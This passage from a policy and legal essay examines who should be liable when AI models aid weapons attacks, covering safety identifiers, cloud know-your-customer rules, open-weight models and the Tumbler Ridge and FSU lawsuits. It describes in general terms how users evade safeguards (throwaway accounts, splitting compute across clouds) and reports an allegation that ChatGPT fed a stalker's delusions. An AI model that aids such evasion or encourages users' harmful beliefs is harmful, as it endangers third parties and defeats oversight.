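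Few application firms can negotiate these terms. In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a report on a discussion among Singapore companies, officials and academics, Norhashim notes that deployers with few suppliers to choose from may face a "take it or leave it" offer. Banks negotiate more successfully, partly because regulators hold them directly liable for failures, which gives them a strong reason to bargain. Norhashim adds that laws against unfair contract terms limit how much risk a company can pass on.

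Victims never signed the contracts in which application firms agree to indemnify developers, so they can still sue the developer. The indemnity is worth little to the developer if the application firm has no money.

A contract may still affect what courts expect of the application firm. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, customers must ensure that their end users follow OpenAI's technical documentation, which recommends the moderation filter and safety identifiers. A firm that ignored both would give victims a fairly simple argument for negligence, that its supplier had told it about cheap precautions and it took neither.

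### Safety identifiers, step by step

The tutoring firm attaches the student's scrambled code to every request. For a visitor who hasn't logged in, it can send a code for the session. The codes do not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so a firm that offers both typed and spoken tutoring must send them separately for each.

OpenAI's response to a suspicious request depends on the subject. For biology and chemistry, it may hold back the answer while it runs further checks, and the student sees nothing if the request fails them. If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the student's code, and every later GPT-5 request carrying that code returns an error. OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock individual codes, so a student flagged by mistake would stay blocked. Other students keep their access unless the firm's overall traffic keeps crossing the high-risk thresholds after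 a warning.

When OpenAI suspects cyber misuse, it may temporarily suspend access to its strongest cyber models while it reviews the activity. It admits that it will sometimes flag legitimate security research. If requests carry user identifiers, OpenAI can suspend one user, after human review and warnings, instead of the whole organisation. A firm that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask for its access back before a seven-day period ends. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests as they arrive.

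Suppose an application earns $10,000 a day and one user's behaviour gets it suspended for seven days. Without user identifiers, the firm loses $70,000 in sales and probably some customers for good, whereas with them it loses one subscription. Adding identifiers takes a few lines of code, so any sensible firm would do it.

The suspension works as a private fine for failing to tell users apart. OpenAI can impose it in days, without going to court or waiting for anyone to get hurt. It also penalizes firms that could never pay damages, because it takes away future income, and larger firms lose more. A negligence suit comes years after an attack, by which time the application firm may have closed.

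But this fine doesn't punish a firm for letting misuse through. A firm that doesn't send identifiers could lose its whole business because of one user, so it has a strong reason to screen requests. Once it sends identifiers, it may lose only one subscription over the same user, and it gains less from screening. The threat of losing all access after repeated violations offsets this to some extent. Legal liability could do more, by making the firm answer for whether it acted on the warnings it received.

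Identifiers also depend on the accounts behind them. If people can open many accounts with throwaway email addresses, the firm will send several identifiers for one person. This is why OpenAI asks application firms to stop blocked users from returning. Tying each log-in to a bank card would make that much easier, though it would exclude some students who don't have one.

### Gateways and overlapping policies

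An application that uses a gateway needs the gateway to pass the code on. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* says that an application sends the web-hosting company a single code, which Vercel translates into the format that the receiving company expects. Vercel does this for OpenAI's models, including when they run on Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, for Anthropic's models on several clouds, and for models that Meta serves. If one provider is unavailable and Vercel reroutes the request to another, it sends the code too.

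Identifiers can therefore pass through a long chain of companies, and a firm can't reasonably claim that using a gateway made them impossible. But the code goes to whichever company serves the request. If Amazon runs an Anthropic model, Amazon receives the code, and blocking the student there may not affect the student's requests to other companies.

Each company along the same route adds its own usage policy. Anthropic's policy applies to businesses that buy its models directly, to those that buy through a cloud provider, and to the end users of whatever they build. It forbids all of them to design, produce or acquire biological, chemical, nuclear or explosive weapons. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also require a customer buying through a cloud provider to obey that provider's policies. If the tutoring app reaches Claude, Anthropic's model, through Vercel and Amazon, it has to comply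 with all three companies' policies. If the gateway then switches the request to an OpenAI model, OpenAI's policy applies too.

In practice, the firm must follow the strictest rule and can lose access at several points, but it still does much of the enforcement itself. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's cloud required customers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their users complied and to cooperate with requests for information. Anthropic received data such as the volume of use, but not the customers' content. A developer that relies on its customers in this way has a good argument that they should share the liability.

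### Where deployer liability fails

Many application deployers have too little money to pay a large damages award, so the threat of even larger damages would not make them more careful. Compulsory insurance would help victims, but insurers would struggle to price coverage for thousands of small products, each with a tiny chance of contributing to an attack.

Small firms would also get almost no practice at catching weapons-related misuse. Suppose one user in ten million is planning an attack. An application with 20,000 users would have about a one-in-500 chance of having even one such user, while a service with a billion users would have about a hundred. Nearly every suspicious message the small firm saw would be innocent, so it would never learn what a real case looks like. If it feared liability, it would probably block whole subjects, which wouldn't affect a hotel-booking assistant but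 would make a chemistry tutor much less useful.

Even a skilled deployer sees only the activity in its own product. Someone might ask a chemistry tutor about one step of a project, a coding assistant about another and a shopping agent about supplies, and each request could look ordinary. Each firm creates its own user identifiers, so these would not necessarily link the requests. It would be unfair to hold the tutoring firm liable for missing a pattern visible only in the combined records of three companies.

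The deployer may also be the wrongdoer. A group that wants help with a weapon can open a business account and write its own application, which leaves no independent firm between the group and the model. The group would make up its own safety identifiers, so they would not reliably show who was asking. Having to pay damages would hardly deter people planning a massacre. Dishonest resellers are a milder form of this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict reselling, and Anthropic also bans services that disguise which product a request comes from.

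Deployer liability is most useful against honest but careless firms that have enough money to lose. It could reasonably require them to know their users, restrict each product to its intended purpose, and act when a developer warns them about a user. Another company has to check the deployers. A developer can do this when it sells access directly, but when a deployer buys access through a cloud service, the cloud provider is better placed to do it because it holds the account and receives the payment.

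## The case for duties on cloud and hosting providers

A cloud provider may be the only company able to stop a group that runs an open-weight model in its own application on rented machines. The provider has the group's payment details and can switch off the machines.

The hosting market is also concentrated. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about two-thirds of a $180 billion world market for rented computing infrastructure. Regulators can supervise a few large hosts more easily than application firms, and these hosts can afford compliance staff and large damages awards.

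Hosts already hold some identity records. Providers do not all collect the same data before opening an account, but they normally require an email address and a payment method, according to comments summarised in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. That is more than the scrambled code a developer receives from an application, but email addresses are free and criminals can steal cards. The bureau also describes hackers who quickly move from one rented server to another, and foreign resellers who may not track who their customers are.

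### Four things a host can do

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that companies supplying computing power should act as intermediaries between regulators and AI companies. They point out that airlines already verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some, and that cloud providers already have legal duties concerning child sexual abuse material. They propose four roles:

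- As securers, providers protect the models on their machines from theft. A thief who copies a closed model can run it without the developer's monitoring, much as anyone can run an open-weight one.
- As record keepers, they note who used how much computing power and when, so that investigators can trace an incident to a real person or company.
- As verifiers, they check who a customer is and whether its activity matches what it has declared.
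- As enforcers, they limit or cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate matter. In many cases the provider would hand over its records only when existing law required it, for example under a warrant. Very large training runs might justify automatic reports.

Without opening a customer's files, a cloud provider can probably tell from billing and hardware data whether the customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the work uses. Learning finer details, such as what data the model was trained on, currently requires access to the customer's code and data. Catching weapons misuse depends on such details. Without that access, a provider could see that a customer had run a model on eight chips for a week, but not whether the questions it answered were about vaccines or weapons.

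### Checking the largest customers

Egan and Heim had earlier described the verifying role in detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), drawing on banks' identity checks. The provider would check the customer company, its key staff and its beneficial owners (the people who really own or control it). It would collect proof of incorporation and the owners' names, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers, compare them with government registries, and ask in general terms what the computing power was for.

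The checks would apply only to customers whose projects use more than a threshold number of calculations, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours it bills. Egan and Heim suggest starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, a run that cost an estimated $50 million, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of models when they wrote. The provider would receive warnings as a customer approached the threshold, for instance at 50% and 80%, and would end access if the customer reached it without passing the checks. Some customers would try to stay under the threshold by splitting a project among several accounts or clouds. Providers would therefore have to look for single buyers posing as several, and share information with competitors in a way that antitrust law allows.

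Of the customers who passed, providers would report to the government only the minority that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as a company on a sanctions list, one with unclear funding, or one asking for far more computing power than today's leading models need.

### Why a computing threshold misses attackers

Both proposals mainly target companies that train frontier models. Egan and Heim's scheme does not cover running finished models. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models, although they add that the same four roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. The exclusion covers services like Amazon's Bedrock, which would handle the student's question to the chemistry tutor.

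By a rough calculation, a single attacker would fall far below the threshold. A language model performs about two calculations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or fragment of a word, that it generates. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and generates a million tokens, enough to fill several novels, performs about 2 × 10¹⁷ calculations. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. Someone who obtained a million tokens of weapons advice would have used about one hundred-millionth of the threshold, the same as a student who obtained a million tokens of help with chemistry homework.

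Egan and Heim acknowledge that some less advanced models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons without needing much computing power. They argue that a compute threshold low enough to catch every such model would produce too much information to be useful, and they leave those risks to other safeguards.

The identity records and the power to cut people off carry over better. Police who trace an attack to a rented server will want the name behind the account, and a provider can keep a banned customer out only if it can recognise them when they return. But checks would have to depend on the service a customer wants instead of the amount of computing power. A host could demand full identification from anyone who wants to use a model with dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and only a working payment card from everyone else. This is workable when the host supplies the model, but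 on a bare rented server the customer loads the model and the host may not know which one it is.

### The Commerce rule and its successors

US efforts to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers began as a response to hacking. In January 2021, after Russian-linked hackers had broken into US government networks, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to require such checks. According to Allison and Triolo, industry objections stalled the effort early in the Biden administration. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI revived it and also called for reports on foreign customers who train large models.

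The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2024 proposal combined the two orders. Providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, whatever their size, and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce could order providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of such activity, or for customers in a country where it was common.

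A provider could avoid the identity checks by showing that it followed good practice in deterring abuse. This exemption, a kind of safe harbour, was perhaps the most useful part of the proposal for catching misuse, because it would have rewarded providers for looking for abuse as well as for collecting documents.

Commerce took comments until April 2024 but does not appear to have finished the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks rested on Trump's own order from 2021. In spring 2026, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology) that cloud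 providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers.

Congress has focused on China. The Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House and was before the Senate in spring 2026, would extend export controls on computing hardware to remote use through the cloud. The same think-tank fellow argues that the act would need effective customer checks to work, and cites Shenzhen University's use of restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, which Reuters journalists discovered in Chinese procurement documents. A January draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require providers to verify foreign customers and alert intelligence agencies about certain ones.

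American law generally prohibits cloud companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), a bill introduced in June, would let these companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Existing law already allows disclosure in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, so a host that sees an imminent attack can call the police. A host that sees something worrying but less urgent has a legal reason to stay silent, and the bill would not change that if the customer were a domestic extremist. Any duty on hosts to report weapons misuse would therefore need a broader permission than the bill provides.

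The executive branch then acted without waiting for Congress. Since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security had held that renting out computing capacity did not fall under export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore use chips abroad that they could not buy, as McQue (2026) describes in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this loophole.

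The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

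This gives data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their largest customers, but it does almost nothing about weapons misuse by an individual. Someone planning an attack might need one chip or eight, and could live anywhere. The abandoned 2024 approach addressed this problem better because its identity checks had no minimum size, but it too left out American customers.

### Open-weight models

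The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, so the remaining places to intervene are the repository that distributes the files, the server that runs them and the application built on the model.

Repositories can remove a model or restrict who downloads it. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale studied how the software site GitHub, the image-model site Civitai, and Hugging Face do this. They consider models unusually hard to moderate because a model can contain objectionable content, as a document can, and is also an open-ended tool whose harm depends on its user. The platforms rely on licences that forbid some uses, limits on access, automated scanning, and policies developed in public. Gorwa and Veale regard these practices as important but limited.

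In practice, whoever uploads a model has much of the control over it. Hugging Face lets uploaders require people to share contact details and accept conditions before downloading, but most models have no such requirements. The company sometimes intervenes itself. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board, after researchers objected publicly.

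Automated scanning works best for hidden malicious code. Weapons knowledge is harder to find, because someone has to run the model and test it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged for problems such as files that can run hidden code. They found 3,757 of them, or 22%, in at least one public software project, and found flagged models in more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face. People had also made 419 fine-tuned versions. The study concerns unsafe software and does not directly address weapons, but its findings suggest that warning labels alone will not keep people from using a model.

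Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. If a proper test for dangerous abilities cost $1,000, testing them all would cost more than $2 billion, and most of the money would go to testing small models that could not help anyone build a weapon. It seems reasonable to impose a narrower duty, under which a repository would require evidence of testing for the most capable models and their modified versions, and promptly remove any version it learns was published for weapons use. Removal would make that version harder for newcomers to find, though existing copies would remain.

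Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers have much more control. They choose which models to offer and receive every request, so they can filter requests and suspend users much as OpenAI does on its own service. Amazon exempts gpt-oss from the storage of flagged traffic, which is hard to justify on safety grounds because the developer does not monitor that traffic either. Hosts should have the same duty to look for weapons misuse on open and closed models that are equally capable. Otherwise, an attacker blocked from using one model can switch to another that the same company offers.

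The application deployer also has more to do when it runs an open-weight model on a rented server. The tutoring firm would have no developer to hold back a suspicious answer or block a student's safety identifier, so it would need to filter and review answers itself. Since the firm chose that arrangement, perhaps to save money or protect students' privacy, it is fair to expect the firm to replace the safeguards it gave up.

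Developers are still responsible, mainly for the decision to release the model's files. They should test how dangerous the model would be with its refusals removed. But holding them liable for every later misuse would probably end the open release of capable models, including for laboratories that need to inspect a model or keep patient data on their own computers. A negligence standard is a better fit because it would give a good defence to a developer that tested a modified version and found little danger, but not to one that skipped the test.

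### Privacy, home computers and lawful customers

Cloud companies promise hospitals, banks and other businesses not to look at their data. Some sell "confidential computing", which is designed to make looking impossible. A duty to inspect everything would force cloud companies to break that promise, and lawful customers might move to countries without one.

Supporters reply that identity checks do not require a provider to read anything. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology defends the checks well on this ground, comparing them to those banks perform without anyone calling it surveillance, but it concedes that they will not reveal what a customer is doing. The reasonable compromise is to require companies that rent out bare machines to verify customers' identities and respond to warnings, and to require those that supply the model and process the requests to monitor for misuse as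 well.

People with suitable computers can run open models without a host. OpenAI designed the larger gpt-oss model to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip and the smaller one to run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Duties on hosts still matter for the largest open models, which need several expensive chips, and for cyber operations that run many agents at once. But these duties will become less useful if small models keep improving. For models that fit on a laptop, the last dependable safeguard is the developer's decision whether to publish.

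The burden on ordinary customers is a more immediate concern. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told the Commerce Department that identity checks are costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse at scale. It wanted the government to encourage good practice in detecting abuse instead. Some earlier commenters had argued that malicious hackers are savvy enough to evade the checks. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the trade body asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models.

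These groups represent companies that would pay for the checks, but their objection about effectiveness has some merit. A professional hacker can buy a false identity, and someone planning an attack can lie on a certificate. Less skilled attackers are more likely to use their own names, as many criminals do, and checks would slow them down or leave a record. A false certificate would also give the provider a clear reason to close the account.

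The number of honest customers shut out depends on how many people the checks cover. Suppose a cloud provider has 10 million customers and 1% of honest ones can't produce the right documents. Checking everyone would shut out about 100,000 people, most of whom only want to host a website or store files. If only 200,000 customers rent AI chips or use the most capable models, checking only them would shut out about 2,000. An appeals process could readmit many of them, and universities could vouch for their own students and researchers.

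Making providers pay damages is harder to justify than requiring them to run checks. Suppose a provider earns $17,000 by renting eight chips for a month to a customer who secretly uses them to prepare an attack. Under strict liability, the provider could owe billions even though it had promised not to inspect the customer's work and had no means of detecting the crime. It would respond by refusing unfamiliar customers or inspecting everyone's work. Fines for skipping required checks would give it a reason to be careful without pushing it to do either. Victims should be able to claim damages when the provider's own carelessness contributed to the harm, for instance if it let a banned customer return under the same name and card.

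## The case for limiting liability to users and companies that knew

Supporters of a narrow liability rule want courts to hold liable only the attacker and any company that knew about the misuse and kept serving the attacker. They would treat other AI companies like a car-rental firm, which does not normally pay when a customer deliberately drives into a crowd, or a phone company, which does not pay when kidnappers call in a ransom demand. In both cases the criminal is to blame, and the company sold a useful service to someone who abused it.

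The case for this limit depends heavily on what "knew" means. Every large AI company knows that some of its users must be planning crimes. It may also know that a particular account has set off an alarm or, in rare cases, that a particular person intends to attack a particular school. General awareness can't be enough for liability, because it would make every company liable for every attack. The dispute is over how much a company has to know about one account before it must act, and whether closing the account is enough.

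### Why a narrow rule appeals

Most people who ask a chatbot about violence are harmless. According to Kitson's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (2026), Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist writing a murder plot or a scientist studying pathogens from someone planning a real crime. Barez thinks a credible threat emerges only from behaviour across many sessions. If so, a company with a wide duty to catch attackers would have to keep and analyse everyone's conversations.

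Jenin Younes, a civil rights lawyer, told Kitson that mandatory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, worries that monitoring tools would flag members of minority groups more often. People might also stop talking to chatbots about their mental health if they thought the police could hear about it.

Liability for failing to report would also distort a company's choices. Suppose a report to the police costs $100 to prepare, and a company that fails to report a future attacker owes $50 million. The company saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of carrying out an attack is above one in 500,000. Police would receive so many reports about novelists and angry teenagers that they might well miss the serious ones. The company would have a similar incentive to refuse questions, since turning away a mining student who asks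 about explosives costs it almost nothing.

A weakness of this position is that mass attackers are often dead or penniless by the time anyone sues, so if only the wrongdoer is liable, usually nobody pays. Supporters can reply that the state could compensate victims from a public fund, as many governments already do for violent crime. That would help the victims, but it would not give companies a reason to prevent future attacks.

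### What the Supreme Court requires

Three recent US Supreme Court decisions make it hard to hold a company liable for a crime that a customer committed.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man who died in a 2017 Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They relied on an anti-terrorism law that lets American victims sue anyone who aids such an attack by knowingly giving substantial assistance. The relatives argued that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms and had done too little to remove it.

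The Court rejected the claim unanimously. It asked whether the companies had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack, and found that they had merely offered the group the same service they offered everyone else. The relatives had not alleged that the gunman used the platforms. The Court also found no duty requiring a communications company to cut off customers after discovering that they were using its service for crime.

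*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) involved a supply chain much like the one in AI. Gun makers sell to distributors, distributors sell to dealers, and some dealers sell illegally to people who supply Mexican drug cartels. Mexico argued that the makers aided those illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers they knew were breaking the law. The Court again disagreed unanimously. Aiding a crime means wanting it to succeed and acting to help it succeed. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the makers assisted, and failing to police independent retailers was not enough. By the same reasoning, a model developer does not aid an attack just because it knows that some application firms it supplies are careless.

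*Cox v. Sony* (2026) is the closest case to that of a host with a suspect customer. Sony and other music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing songs illegally. Over about two years, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for illegal sharing and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the award but upheld part of the liability, which the Supreme Court reversed in March 2026. The Court held that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. The music companies could prove intent by showing that Cox had encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. It was not enough that Cox kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

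Suppose a developer tells a cloud provider that one of its customers has spent three weeks asking suspicious questions about toxic chemicals. The provider does nothing, and the customer carries out an attack. If courts followed *Cox*, the provider would not be liable for aiding the attack. It would probably not be liable under *Taamneh* either, unless it knew about the plan or had given the customer unusual help. Making companies pay whenever they "knew and carried on", as supporters of this position propose, would therefore extend American law on secondary liability.

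The Court said in *Taamneh* that a supplier might still be liable if its goods were so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group amounted to aiding a foreseeable attack. It cited a 1943 case about a drug company that kept mailing morphine to a doctor in quantities far beyond any normal practice. A host that knowingly rents web space to an extremist is in a position similar to Twitter's, but one that removes a model's biological safeguards for a customer it already suspects is closer to the drug company. Criminal law is stricter in one respect, because a company that knowingly provides services to a designated foreign terrorist organisation commits a federal crime even if it hopes no attack takes place.

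All three decisions also concern responsibility for someone else's wrongdoing, and none decided whether a company had itself been careless. A 2005 federal statute protects gun makers from most negligence suits, but AI companies have no equivalent protection. This is why shooting victims accuse OpenAI of negligence as well as of aiding the attacker.

### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Social media companies can usually rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection does not cover information that the company helped to create. ChatGPT composes its answers, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that someone else provided them.

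Justice Neil Gorsuch made roughly this point in 2023 during the hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*, a companion case to *Taamneh*, but the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. The law's two original sponsors in Congress have also said that it does not cover generative AI. No appeals court appears to have settled the question. A cloud provider has a better argument for immunity than a developer, because it can say that the answer came from another company's model. A repository that only distributes files uploaded by others has an even stronger argument.

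Section 230 may not block a claim about failing to warn, either. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court in California allowed such a claim against a company that had allegedly learned that two men were using its modeling-industry website to find victims. However, the company got its information from outside the site, whereas OpenAI learns about a user largely from the user's own conversations.

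Companies may also have a free speech defence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. OpenAI now faces the same argument over a shooting.

### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. One victim's widow is suing OpenAI in federal court and says ChatGPT helped plan the attack. In August 2026 a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

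OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have discovered the gunman's intentions and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow suing the company has told the court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on these arguments, and nobody has yet established what difference ChatGPT made.

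The no-duty argument starts from a general rule that people need not protect strangers from other people's crimes. The main exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. California's highest court held that the psychologist had a duty to take reasonable care to protect her, because of the special relationship between therapist and patient.

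Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Kitson that under current law a chatbot has no such relationship with its user. Sharma adds that therapists, unlike AI companies, are licensed and trained to judge threats. These are good reasons not to apply the therapist's full duty to AI companies, although a company can hire people with that training.

A special relationship matters only if the complaint is that the company failed to step in. Anyone whose own conduct increases a danger ordinarily owes reasonable care even without such a relationship. If ChatGPT gave an attacker useful advice, the victims can argue that OpenAI's product did something harmful, rather than that OpenAI failed to call the police. Courts will have to separate these complaints, because limiting liability to companies that knew makes much more sense when a company failed to step in than when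 its product gave dangerous answers.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

Nobody disputes that OpenAI's staff looked at the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account before the shooting. Over several days in June 2025, the attacker described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

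In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that human reviewers had considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. According to the letter, they closed the account but did not refer it because they had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

British Columbia makes the more damaging allegation that the review team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the company's leadership refused, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The province also says that a single telephone call could have prevented the shooting. No court has tested these claims. Who made the decision could affect the size of an award, because California generally allows punitive damages against a company only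 if a senior manager took part in the misconduct or approved it.

A rule covering companies that "knew and carried on" might not make OpenAI liable even if everything in the province's complaint is true. The company knew about the account and stopped serving it, but it failed to tell anyone and then failed to keep the attacker from coming back. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the system missed this one. Supporters of a narrow rule therefore have to decide whether closing a dangerous account is all the law should require. That seems reasonable for spam or fraud, but much less so when the company's own staff have seriously discussed whether the user might kill people.

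On December 7, 2026, a less redacted version of OpenAI's motion to dismiss became public. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, and says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. After a series of such responses, the attacker complained about the newer model and said they were switching to other AI tools. OpenAI says that the attacker's use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

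The 1,800 refusals are evidence that the safeguards often worked, but they also mean that OpenAI's software detected a problem 1,800 times. Whether the company therefore knew about the problem is probably the hardest question for such a rule. If every automatic refusal counted as knowledge, OpenAI would be treated as knowing about millions of harmless people. If only review by an employee counted, a company could reduce its liability by employing fewer reviewers. A sensible rule would count a pattern of serious alarms on one account as knowledge, whether or not anybody had read them.

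The only notable ruling so far is Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley's December order to release the attacker's conversations, except the parts about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press reported that she also found OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. If later courts agree, chatbot companies will find it harder to argue that privacy law stopped them from contacting the police.

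The court may never decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. Weichel reported that the company argued in September that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that the decision not to report the attacker was made in the United States.

### Who decides when to call the police

OpenAI has loosened its reporting criteria since June 2025. O'Leary wrote that reviewers no longer expect a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before treating the danger as imminent, and that mental health specialists help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account to the police. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on the thresholds in its automated systems.

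OpenAI chose these standards itself and can change them again. It did not answer Global News's question about exactly when the new criteria took effect. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the company would apply the criteria to accounts it had flagged earlier, but a spokesperson did not confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for reporting (Fortune, 2026). The federal Bill C-34 would require protocols for conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026) and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the new rules (Torys, *Bill C-34*, 2026). In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but did not make clear whether he meant C-34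 or another bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

Canadian experts had already disagreed about the approach. Law professor Michael Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* opposed using a law written for social media to police private conversations with a chatbot (Geist, 2026). The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* cited Tumbler Ridge as a reason to cover chatbots immediately. Geist has a point about privacy, since private conversations deserve different treatment from public posts. But OpenAI already reads some private conversations and decides which ones to report. A statute could limit that practice as well as require it, for instance by barring companies from sending a user's conversations to the police unless the danger reaches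 a set level.

The therapist's duty would be a poor model for that threshold because it depends on an identifiable victim, and someone planning a mass shooting or a chemical attack may never name one. A better test would be whether trained reviewers think the person seriously intends to cause death or grave injury. Some of the people Kitson interviewed or cited would give the decision to an independent body, which could assess the threat without first learning who the user is. This would take the decision away from a company worried about its reputation, but the body would have to work quickly and at all hours.

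### An account that came back

A lawsuit in the California courts fits the narrow rule better than either shooting. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk and humiliate her. She alleges that OpenAI deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it. The account allegedly contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting.

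Doe also says that OpenAI called her abuse report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. Police later arrested the man, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). When Doe sued in April, OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts.

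If Doe proves her allegations, OpenAI knew about a particular person and kept serving them. It would also have had the names of possible victims, as the psychologist did in *Tarasoff*. Even supporters of a very limited rule should want a company to be liable for that. A good reason for restoring the user's account would be a defence, since reviewers must be free to correct false alarms, but the company would have to explain what convinced its staff that the alarm was false.

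### Florida's own case

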